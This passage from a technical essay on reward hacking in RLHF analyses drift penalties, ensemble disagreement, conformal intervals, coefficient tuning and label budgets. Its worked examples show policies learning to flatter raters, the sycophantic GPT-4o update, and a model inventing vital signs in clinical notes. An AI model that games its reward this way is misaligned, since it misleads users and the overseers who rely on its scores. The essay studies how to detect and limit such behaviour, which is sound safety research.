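Optimization also changes what low disagreement means. The penalty steers the policy away only from responses on which the ensemble members disagree, so low disagreement late in training may mean that the policy is behaving well or that it is exploiting errors the members share.

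Developers make matters worse when they record only one label per pair, because a pair that would split raters 51 to 49 can then leave the same record as one that would split them 99 to 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that this makes a reward model's confidence less reliable. They suggest collecting graded labels and training on the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. This should help the members disagree in the right places, though it can't reveal a mistake that the raters share.

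### Conformal intervals after the policy moves

Conformal prediction doesn't need independent ensemble members because it checks its intervals against held-out ratings. Its guarantee fails under drift because the policy can shift toward the responses that the intervals miss.

Suppose that in the three-response example the intervals contain 90.1% of ratings for the adequate and good answers, but never contain the rating of the flattering one. Coverage on the reference policy's responses is 90%, which matches the guarantee. It falls to 87% at β = 1 and 49% at β = 0.5, even though the intervals haven't changed. The developer could not have predicted this drop from the held-out data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make their intervals less reliable.

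Weighted conformal prediction is meant to fix this. It weights each held-out response by π/π_ref so that the held-out data resemble what the policy writes now. The method suits language models unusually well because people's rating of a given response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, and the developer can compute the weights exactly if the held-out responses came from the reference policy.

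As the policy drifts, a few responses soon carry nearly all the weight, and the held-out data are then worth about n/C equally weighted ratings. With 1,000 ratings, that is about 460 at β = 1 and only 5 at β = 0.5. Since C is at least e^KL, evaluating a policy with a KL of 10 nats would take at least 22,000 held-out ratings to get the equivalent of one equally weighted rating.

When the weights become this uneven, the method stops giving useful intervals. The new response counts toward the total weight, but its rating is unknown, so the method treats its share of the weight as if the rating could be anything. At β = 0.5, the flattering answer has a weight of 457. If the 1,000 held-out responses included one other flattering answer, the new one would have about 31% of the total weight. That is more than the 10% that a 90% interval may leave out, so the interval is infinitely wide. This is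 the correct result, because the data contain almost no information about that answer. But an excellent answer that was equally rare would also get an infinite interval.

Adaptive conformal inference, an online variant that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, updates the intervals as outcomes arrive. If α_t is the share of outcomes that the method currently allows its intervals to miss, then for a 90% target

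α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(0.1 − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Each miss makes the next interval wider. The average coverage over a long run approaches 90% even if the responses keep changing. But every update needs an actual rating of a response from the current policy, so the method uses up the trusted labels that a cheap signal was meant to save. A good long-run average can also hide a short burst of misses just as the policy discovers a new exploit.

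Pan and colleagues compared a weighted and an adaptive version with their own method. On HelpSteer, the weighted version explained 43.8% of the variation in ratings and the adaptive version 47.6%, both well below their own method. But no policy was being trained, so the comparison doesn't test whether any of the three withstands drift.

### Which errors each signal catches

The signals fail on different errors:

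| Case | KL divergence | Chi-squared, support or outlier distance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare response that some reward models overrate | limits the damage if tails are light | usually catches it | catches it |
| rare response that every reward model overrates | limits the damage if tails are light | usually catches it | misses it |
| common response that the raters misjudge | misses it | misses it | misses it |
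| rare response that really is excellent | holds the policy back | often holds the policy back | holds it back if members disagree |

Combining drift with disagreement therefore makes sense, because a measure of coverage can catch some errors that the members of an ensemble share. But no combination helps with the third row. Suppose the reference policy already gives the flattering answer 30% of the time, the good one 30% and the adequate one 40%, and raters consistently prefer flattery. At β = 1, training raises the share of flattering answers to 93%, and the average true reward falls from −0.3 to −1.8. The KL divergence is only 0.90 and C is 2.9, almost the same as for the policy with the chi-squared penalty, whose average true reward was 0.97.

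Reward models trained on these raters' choices would also agree with one another, and the flattering answers would be neither outliers nor unsupported. But nearly a third of the reference policy's responses contain this error, so carefully rechecking a few dozen of them would be enough to find it.

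## Can the setting be tuned without a better measure than the reward model?

Developers usually tune a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best result. When the setting limits trust in a reward model, they need something other than that reward model to judge the results.

### Tuning on the proxy score

Suppose a developer trains policies for the three-response example at β = 2, 1 and 0.5 and compares their average proxy rewards. These are 0.54, 0.75 and 2.28, so the developer keeps the policy trained at β = 0.5, whose average true reward is −0.46. Trying smaller values of β makes the outcome worse, because as β approaches zero, the average proxy reward approaches 4 and the average true reward approaches −2.

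Tuning δ or λ on the proxy score fails in the same way. Training with no caution maximizes the proxy reward, so no cautious policy can score higher. Unless noise or imperfect training changes the result, the developer will end up trusting the reward model completely.

Including the penalty in the score doesn't help. For any given policy, E[R] − β·KL increases as β falls, so the best achievable value does too. Ambiguity sets have the same problem, because a smaller set contains fewer bad rewards and the guaranteed worst case therefore looks best at δ = 0. Assuming a nearly perfect proxy gives a better-looking guarantee than allowing for large errors, whether or not the assumption is true.

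### Validators that share the error

A more careful developer might judge the policies with a second reward model trained on the same comparisons. Suppose this validator gives the adequate and good answers the same scores as the proxy does, but gives the flattering one 1.1 instead of 4. Its error on that answer is 3.1, about half the proxy's error of 6. But it still scores the flattering answer slightly above the good one, so its average score is highest when the policy always flatters, and the developer again chooses the smallest β.

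Real validators may well share such errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' biases to the comparisons used to train them. On average, the biased features it studied correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Fine-tuning the models on extra comparisons that marked the biased response as worse reduced the mismatch. New labels can therefore help, but a second model trained on the old labels would probably learn much the same bias.

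A judge from the same model family has a similar risk, because models that share pretraining tend to share mistakes. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the proxy and the gold model were both versions of DeBERTa-v3.

But a validator can help without being better than the proxy in every respect. Suppose a crude one gives the good answer 1 and both of the others 0, even though flattery is worse than an adequate answer. Its average is then the probability of the good answer, which peaks near β = 0.75. The true reward there is 0.48, below the 0.56 at the best β but above the untrained policy's 0.40. The crude validator helps because it doesn't share the error that the policy exploits.

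Tuning also optimizes a measure much less than training does. Picking the best of 20 policies is a form of best-of-n sampling, with a KL divergence of about 2, while training can reach 30 or more. A measure that is too easy to fool for training may therefore still be good enough for tuning. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) relied on this in *Correlated Proxies*, when they used a large reward model as the true reward in an RLHF experiment. They used it to compare penalty coefficients but didn't train a policy on it, because they had found that enough optimization could hack it too.

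Diagnostics for reward hacking also need an outside check. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies a signal of hacking in best-of-n sampling, based on how well calibrated the reward model is at its highest scores. It presents the signal as a pre-deployment audit that requires independent verification against the ground truth. One reason for caution is that the same signal could help someone optimize against a weak reward model.

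### The best of many noisy scores

Even with an unbiased validator, the winning setting usually looks better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) fix some of the original paper's other numbers but confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

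The same calculation applies to tuning. Suppose that several settings are equally good and that each one's score varies randomly by 1 point from prompt to prompt, independently of the others. The winner's score will then be too high by this much on average:

| Settings tried | 50 validation prompts | 512 validation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
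| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Wang and colleagues had 512 validation prompts and tried 20 combinations of settings for their winning method. On these assumptions, tuning could account for up to half of its 0.16 lead over GRPO, or less if they averaged results over several seeds.

If the settings are equally good, choosing any of them does no harm, and only the reported score is misleading. The choice gets worse when some settings are noisier than others. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the true reward had a standard deviation of 0.80 across seeds without a penalty, compared with 0.07 under the best chi-squared penalty. If a developer compares ten cautious settings with ten bold ones, all equally good, and the bold ones' scores are three times as noisy, a bold setting will get the top score about 96% of the time.

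The standard remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward the group's average and moves noisier estimates further. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both the 2006 paper and a similar one published a year later took this approach. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same and the developer only gets a more realistic forecast. If the estimates for bold settings are noisier, the choice of setting can change. But the developer has to know how noisy each setting's estimate is, which requires training with several seeds.

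The table also applies only if the developer fixed the list of settings in advance. In practice, people look at one result and then decide what to try next. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that this adaptive reuse can make a held-out set unreliable much faster than testing a fixed list does. Suppose a developer tests 50 changes to a training recipe, one after another, and keeps each one that raises the average score on the same 512 prompts. None of the changes has any effect on average, but each shifts the scores of individual prompts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects are additive, the final recipe will appear to have gained 0.44 points. Picking the best of 50 separate changes would have shown a gain of only 0.05.

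Dwork and colleagues address this by revealing less about the held-out set. Their method reports the score on the training data unless it differs from the held-out score by more than a threshold, and it adds a little noise to its answers. This lets a developer reuse the held-out set many more times. Adding prompts also helps with random error, but neither remedy corrects an error that the validator shares with the proxy.

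### How researchers chose their settings

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a formula for the chi-squared coefficient κ, the price on the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

κ = σ·√(1 − c²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses, and c is the proxy's correlation with the true reward on those responses. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, while an uncorrelated one needs a κ of σ.

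For their experiments, they tried a range of κ values and reported the one with the highest true reward, rather than using this formula to pick a single value. In RLHF, the range ran from σ down to a ten-thousandth of σ. True reward reached 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, compared with 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the untrained policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty.

This is a reasonable way to compare the two penalties at their best. The KL penalty even had an advantage, since Laidlaw and colleagues searched a wider range of coefficients for it. But a developer who couldn't observe the true reward might have picked a much worse coefficient, so the results show what is possible with ideal tuning.

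Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this kind of tuning is infeasible in practice. Their method trains the policy for the worst case among all rewards that have correlation c with the proxy. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose c. Their stated rule is to try several values and keep the policy with the best worst-case return. They can compute that return from the proxy reward and the policy's drift, without knowing the true reward.

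The published results for three simulated tasks fit this rule. For traffic control and blood-glucose control, the chosen c had the best worst case, but a neighboring value had a higher true reward, so c was evidently not chosen for its true reward. For pandemic policy, the chosen value was best on both measures.

The exception is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. Liu and colleagues chose c = 0.4:

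| c | Worst-case return | True reward | Share of behavior the reference policy never showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.13 | 0.136% |
| 0.2 | −0.72 | 7.79 | 0.218% |
| 0.3 | −0.96 | 7.68 | 0.185% |
| 0.4 (chosen) | −1.37 | 8.24 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | −1.21 | 7.38 | 0.215% |
| 0.6 | −1.22 | 6.65 | 0.118% |
| 0.7 | −1.33 | 0.16 | 1.050% |
| 0.8 | −2.86 | 1.02 | 0.058% |
| 0.9 | −5.49 | 0.37 | 0.001% |

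The stated rule would have picked 0.2, and six of the other eight values have a better worst case than 0.4. Liu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.4. It has the highest true reward and the lowest figure in the last column. The worst-case returns leave out behavior that the reference policy never showed, whose true reward could be arbitrarily low. Including that behavior would make 0.4 better than 0.2 if the lowest possible reward were below about −300 on their normalized scale. Either reason could explain the choice, which made little difference because the policy at 0.2 also did well.

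A bigger concern is that the worst-case return is a poor guide to the true reward. The policies at c = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have almost identical worst-case returns, but the one at 0.4 is the best in the table and the other two hardly water any tomatoes. The untrained reference policy has a true reward of 5.96 and, by construction, a worst-case return of exactly 0. Every policy that Liu and colleagues trained with their method had a negative worst-case return, so a developer who followed the rule strictly and included the reference policy among the candidates would never choose a trained one.

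Wang and colleagues used the same gold model for tuning and for the final scores, and they describe no test prompts separate from the 512 used for validation. They call the gold model held out because it is never used to update the policy, which is accurate, but the final scores still aren't independent of the tuning. Scoring the finished policies with a different gold model, on new prompts, would be a better test.

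### Settings that need no tuning

One reply to the circularity is to calculate the setting instead of searching for it. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula does very well in the three-response example, where the correlation of 0.93 gives κ = 0.19. The best policy at that setting gives the good answer 97.5% of the time and the flattering one 2.5%, for an average true reward of 0.92. This improves on the reference policy by 0.53.

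But the formula needs the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which a developer can't calculate from the proxy alone. The developer could estimate it from a sample of responses with trusted labels, but as with Wang and colleagues' pilot, 500 responses would probably include no flattering ones. The proxy and true rewards would then match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1, κ would be zero, and the resulting policy would always flatter.

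The formula can also fail for other reasons. Liu and colleagues used it to calculate κ in the tomato task for nine values of c from 0.1 to 0.9. All nine resulting policies had a true reward below 1, far worse than the reference policy. The same method reached 9.10 when κ was chosen using the true reward. The formula assumes that the policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does, and some of these policies broke that assumption about 3% of the time. Training also has to estimate the chi-squared divergence with a neural network, and that estimate can miss rare behavior.

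Another reply is to select on the worst case, as Liu and colleagues do. The worst case is a much more skeptical measure than the proxy reward, but it depends on the c that the developer assumes. If a policy's average proxy reward is above the reference policy's, its worst-case return rises with c. Judging each policy by its own c therefore favors the most trusting one, at least when training works perfectly. In the three-response example, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, their method gives:

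| Assumed c | Worst-case return | P(flattering) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 2.74 | 100% | −2.00 |

The rule would pick the last row. Judging every policy at the same c would avoid this, but the developer would have to choose that c and could still end up with a bad policy. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the tomato policies at c = 0.4, the policy trained at 0.1 watered almost nothing but had a better worst case (−1.12) than the policy trained at 0.4 (−1.37).

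Liu and colleagues suggest a regret rule to get around this. For each possible c, the rule measures how far a policy's worst-case return falls below the best worst-case return any policy could achieve at that c. It then chooses the policy whose largest gap is smallest. In the three-response example, if c can be anything from 0 to 1, the rule chooses a policy that flatters 17% of the time and earns 0.49, slightly more than the untrained policy. But the rule uses no information about the true reward, so if people valued the flattering answer at −20 instead of −2, it would choose the same policy, which would then earn −2.6.

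The simplest reply is to start with a moderate default. Liu and colleagues recommend this when c is unknown, because training at 0.3 or 0.4 gave fairly robust policies in the traffic and tomato tasks. The three-response example supports them, since their method gives the same excellent policy for any positive c up to about 0.98. But their results on all four simulated tasks are less encouraging:

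| Task | Values of c that beat the reference policy on true reward |
|---|---|
| tomato watering | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| traffic control | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| pandemic policy | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| glucose control | 0.7 to 0.9 |

No value of c works for all four tasks. With c = 0.4, the policies for the pandemic and glucose tasks were much worse than the unchanged reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also searched the same six values of the KL coefficient β for two language models of similar size, and settled on 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other.

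A default setting is safer when the method works across a wide range of settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties tended to work across a wider range than KL penalties. But a default usually comes from someone else's tuning against a trusted measure, so a developer who adopts it assumes that the new reward model has errors like those of the old one.

### The GPT-4o update

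OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed several checks before release. The relevant setting was the balance between reward signals. OpenAI later wrote that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The added user feedback may have made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checked the model with offline evaluations of its abilities, expert testing, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which some users try the new model. The A/B tests measured engagement and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training reward. A model that learned to exploit users' taste for agreement would therefore do well in both training and the A/B tests, and a larger A/B test would only have measured that taste more precisely.

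OpenAI concluded that the offline evaluations, by contrast, weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A quick rating can differ from what the same person would think on reflection, and none of the larger tests measured that difference.

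OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much any one setting contributed. In some conversations, the model's memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did have a better measure than the ratings, namely the doubts of some of its expert testers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over those testers. OpenAI agreed afterwards that it should have paid closer attention to them.

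## How much trusted data the setting needs

A few expert testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that much larger tests missed, so even a small amount of trusted data can be useful. The amount needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. A few hundred labels may be enough to see whether more training still helps. Finding a rare exploit can take thousands of labels on the reference policy's responses, but only a handful on the trained policy's responses once it has started to rely on the exploit.

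### Locating the peak from one set of scores

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case, because one set of scored responses shows the result for many values of n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It starts from responses of the reference policy that have both a proxy score and a true score, and replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. The best of n responses falls at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-n earns

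V(n) = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

and the peak is where the slope is zero:

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. Raising n moves probability from the lower percentiles to the higher ones, and at the peak the responses gained are worth as much as the responses lost. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the scored responses and solves for n numerically.

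In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), so the true reward rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the 100th. V(n) is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which reaches its maximum at both n = 12 and n = 13. If the best possible response has a true reward of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 for best-of-12 and 0.27 for best-of-100.

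*Whether or Where?* proves that V(n) has no more turning points than r(u) does. Khalaf and colleagues state that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this fails for r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In that case V(n) rises to 0.82 at n = 10, falls to 0.18 near n = 1,000 and rises again to 0.91 by n = 100,000. A single peak therefore requires assuming that the reward model's reliability doesn't fail and then recover as scores rise.

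The paper's two main experiments did not test how few labels calibration needs. In the first, HedgeTune found the peak using 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy was exact except among the top-scoring responses, whose ranking it reversed. When this affected the top 5%, a tuned version of best-of-n that picks partly at random among the candidates scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. The second experiment used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million gold scores. There, Khalaf and colleagues found a good setting by ordinary hyperparameter search. They say HedgeTune's calibration has to be done only once, and suggest getting true scores from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge. Either would make ten million scores practical to collect, but the chosen setting would be only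 as reliable as those scores.

### How many of the labels count

With human labels, the difficulty is that best-of-n mostly picks from the top of the range. At n = 64, half of its choices come from roughly the top 1% of scores. If a developer labels M responses at random, the estimate of V(n) is about as precise as one from M·(2n − 1)/n² labels of best-of-n's own choices:

| Labels on random responses | Worth at n = 4 | Worth at n = 12 | Worth at n = 64 |
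|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88 | 32 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 875 | 319 | 62 |

For large n, labeling the responses that best-of-n selects takes fewer labels, but the developer has to label a new batch for each n.

*Whether or Where?* tested small pools of 32 responses per prompt on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, across 65 combinations of task and reward model. The method used half the data to check whether the highest-scoring eighth of responses had below-average correctness and, if so, to choose a cap on n, which it then tested on the other half. Six combinations had this problem overall, all of them in code generation. In those six, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points compared with using all 32 responses, but the gain across all 65 was only 0.9 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the top-eighth statistic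 did, so a developer who already measures ranking accuracy may not need that statistic. A pool of 32 responses also can't show what would happen at n = 64.

HedgeTune could in principle help set a KL coefficient too. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling, with n drawn from a Poisson distribution, closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the proxy's percentile. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the optimal policy's. A developer could therefore use this sampling method to try out many coefficients without training any policy. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 samples per prompt on average, so the method works only for small divergences.

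### Fitting several weights at once

A developer with several imperfect models can also use a small labeled set to decide how far to trust each one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune this way. With one reference policy and one reward model, their policy is

π(y|x) ∝ exp(w₁·log π_ref(y|x) + w₂·R(x, y))

Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1/β gives the usual optimum under a KL penalty. Each additional model adds another term. The method samples candidate answers to a set of calibration questions, scores them with every model and with the true reward, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true reward.

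They fitted weights on 200 questions and tested them on the rest of each benchmark. For multiple-choice science questions, they paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary. The combination generally did at least as well as the better of the two. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing, the fitted w₂ was negative, so the proxy's recommendation counted against an answer. No penalty on drift can do that, since even the strongest KL penalty only reduces the proxy's influence to zero.

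For school mathematics, they pooled four small language models and used each in turn to write the candidates. The table gives average accuracy on 1,119 held-out questions:

| Model writing the answers | On its own | Best of the best-of-n baselines | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
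| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points with the three weaker writers, which is a good gain for 200 questions. They made no difference with the strongest writer.

But the figure of 200 understates the labeling, because each mathematics question had up to 200 candidate answers and every one needed a true reward. A program can score them by comparing up to 40,000 answers with 200 known solutions. For open-ended writing, people would have to judge the candidates, and 200 human labels would cover only one question with 200 candidates. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also tried a shortcut that sets the weights from the means and covariances of the models' scores. It came close to the fitted weights for two of the four writers, but for Gemma-3-1B it did slightly worse than using no pool.

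### Estimating the correlation

To calculate Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient, κ = σ·√(1 − c²), a developer needs only the correlation c between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. To estimate c, people rate a sample of those responses and the developer correlates their ratings with the proxy scores.

The usual interval for a correlation uses the Fisher transformation. With N independent pairs of scores, artanh(c) follows approximately a normal distribution with standard error 1/√(N − 3), provided that the two rewards together roughly follow a bell curve. If the observed correlation is 0.6:

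| Labeled responses | 95% interval for c | √(1 − c²) | √(1 − c²)/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.89 to 0.70 | 1.94 to 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.85 to 0.74 | 1.63 to 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.83 to 0.77 | 1.48 to 1.21 |

A hundred labels determine κ to within about 12% of its value at 0.6, which is well inside the range of settings developers usually search. The robust method of Liu and colleagues is more sensitive. Its worst-case return is in effect the proxy reward minus a penalty on drift, and the weight of that penalty is proportional to the quantity in the last column, which is uncertain by a factor of two with 100 labels.

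The labels must be independent. If the reward model's accuracy varies by prompt, ten responses to each of ten prompts give less information than one response to each of a hundred prompts. The developer still needs at least two responses per prompt, because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt and scores can only be compared within a prompt. Careless ratings lower the observed correlation. If a single rating correlates 0.8 with what people would judge on reflection, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies a true c of 0.75. This error at least makes the setting too cautious rather than too bold.

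The assumption of a bell curve is a bigger worry. When a sample from the three-response example contains no flattering answer, the estimate of c is exactly 1 and the interval has zero width. The interval measures the uncertainty from ordinary errors, but the errors that ruin a policy may not be in the sample.

### Where to draw the labels

Labels on the reference policy's responses establish how good the responses are before training and how well the proxy ranks them. They can't show whether the error has grown since. The next table returns to the three-response example and gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flattering answer:

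| Policy that wrote the responses | Share flattering | Labels needed | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.93 |
| trained with β = 2 | 0.6% | 512 | 0.65 |
| trained with β = 1 | 3.1% | 94 | −0.10 |
| trained with β = 0.5 | 46% | 5 | −0.93 |

The exploit becomes easier to find as the policy uses it more. The correlation in the last column is also useful because, in idealized training, the true reward peaks exactly where that correlation reaches zero. A hundred ratings of the current policy's responses give an interval of about ±0.2 around a correlation of zero, which is enough to distinguish a policy with room to improve, at 0.65, from one at or just past its peak.

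Reweighting old labels to stand in for new ones quickly becomes impractical. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient to evaluate one distribution using samples from another. At a KL divergence of 32.5, where the best method in the regret benchmark peaked, that is over a hundred trillion labels. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that the requirement is stricter, on the scale of the chi-squared divergence, if the estimate must hold for every quantity with a bounded mean square. It also suggests keeping the two distributions close to avoid this problem. Labels from a checkpoint at a KL divergence of 8 may therefore still be useful for a slightly later one, even when labels from the reference policy no longer are.

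A developer can also look for exploits before the real training begins. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) first optimize a temporary policy against the current judge and sample responses from it. They keep rarer responses more often than common ones, so that the sample covers what training might favor under any reward close to the judge's. They call this envelope sampling. Experts label the sample, and the developer repairs the judge before training the final policy.

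In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after it. Replacing the judge's scores with true ones on 256 draws from the original model left the error above 33%. With 256 draws from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%. Covering every possible answer took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. (There were only 116 distinct answers, so many draws were repeats that needed no new label. Longer responses rarely repeat, and each draw would then cost a label.)

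A second test used just eight labels. A small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs. A stronger language model read eight labeled notes and rewrote the judge's instructions. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from the envelope, the share ended at 1.0%. At a rate of 1.6%, eight notes from the original model have a 12% chance of including at least one such case. Eight labels were enough because the stronger model could turn an example into a general written rule, which a correlation or a KL budget can't do. The labels came from another language model, not from physicians, so the result shows that this way of sampling finds a known kind of error with few labels,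 but not how well it would work with human experts.

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward lies within some distance of the judge's, but acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. Envelope samples overrepresent unusual responses by design, so they shouldn't be used to estimate average quality.

### Stopping on an outside evaluation

During training, the simplest use of trusted data is to stop when an outside evaluation gets worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose stopping a job after two consecutive declines and keeping its best checkpoint. They report that 98.3% of the jobs their rule stopped were being overoptimized, compared with 57.1% for a rule that stops every RLHF job at a fixed point. Their rule also caught 99.3% of the overoptimized jobs.

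Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these jobs with artificial curves. They made the curve rise and then fall in 60% of the RLHF jobs and keep rising in the rest. The fixed rule's 57.1% mostly reflects that choice, since a rule that stops every job is right only about the overoptimized ones. When they lowered the overoptimized share to 20%, the fixed rule's figure fell to 20.0%, while theirs was still 89.1%. Noise affected their rule more, and at the highest level they tried, its figure fell to 81.1% and it missed three in ten overoptimized jobs. They say the main evidence still missing is tests on real training records.

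The simulation also leaves out the common case in which quality levels off. If successive evaluations of such a run differ only by chance, any three in a row have a one in six chance of showing two declines, and the rule stops the run 52% of the time over six evaluations. Stopping does little harm if the run has nothing more to gain. But a developer who wants to avoid false alarms should require a decline larger than the evaluation's noise, not just two declines in a row.

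In the simulation, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time. Checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because two declines then took most of the run to appear. Frequent checks are expensive with human labels, but a signal that needs no labels could be used to decide when to check. Miao and colleagues stopped real runs of a 7-billion-parameter model when their outlier detector flagged reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the results considerably better than those of ordinary training, and also better than those of training with a KL penalty.

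The evaluation has to be independent of the reward being optimized. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that uses no new human labels, tracks a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five steps. This can show that progress doesn't carry over to new prompts, but if the score comes from the same reward model used in training, it will have the same errors. Checking other abilities was more informative, and showed that one set of training prompts harmed the model's coding.

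### A possible procedure

These results suggest a way to allocate about 1,500 human labels. The approach combines them, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are illustrative.

The developer begins with a pilot of 100 responses from the reference policy, rated by people who have more time or expertise than the original raters. The pilot provides a quality baseline and a rough estimate of c. It also reveals common errors that no measure of drift or disagreement can detect. The developer then picks a provisional setting from the cautious end of the interval, for example κ = 0.89σ if the observed correlation is 0.6.

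People next provide fresh labels at set levels of drift, such as KL divergences of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. At each level, they compare 200 responses from the new checkpoint with responses from the best checkpoint so far. If the peak lies in this range, the checkpoint nearest to it would keep about 98% of the possible gain under the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, so finer steps would add little.

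The developer should fix the stopping rule before seeing any results, because adjusting it in response to them would make the labels a less reliable check, as happens when a held-out set is reused. One such rule is to continue only if the new checkpoint wins more than half of its 200 comparisons. A checkpoint that people actually prefer 45% of the time would pass about 7% of the time, and one they prefer 40% of the time would almost never pass. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the new one would pass about half the time, but the decision would matter little.

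The developer uses the last 400 labels once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the reference policy on new prompts. They measure the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the developer changes the setting after a disappointing result, the next final test needs new labels.

A win rate can still miss rare, serious failures. If none of the 400 final responses contains one, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 responses, all labeled free of serious failures. It makes more sense to search for such failures directly, by training a separate policy hard against the reward model and having experts read what it writes.
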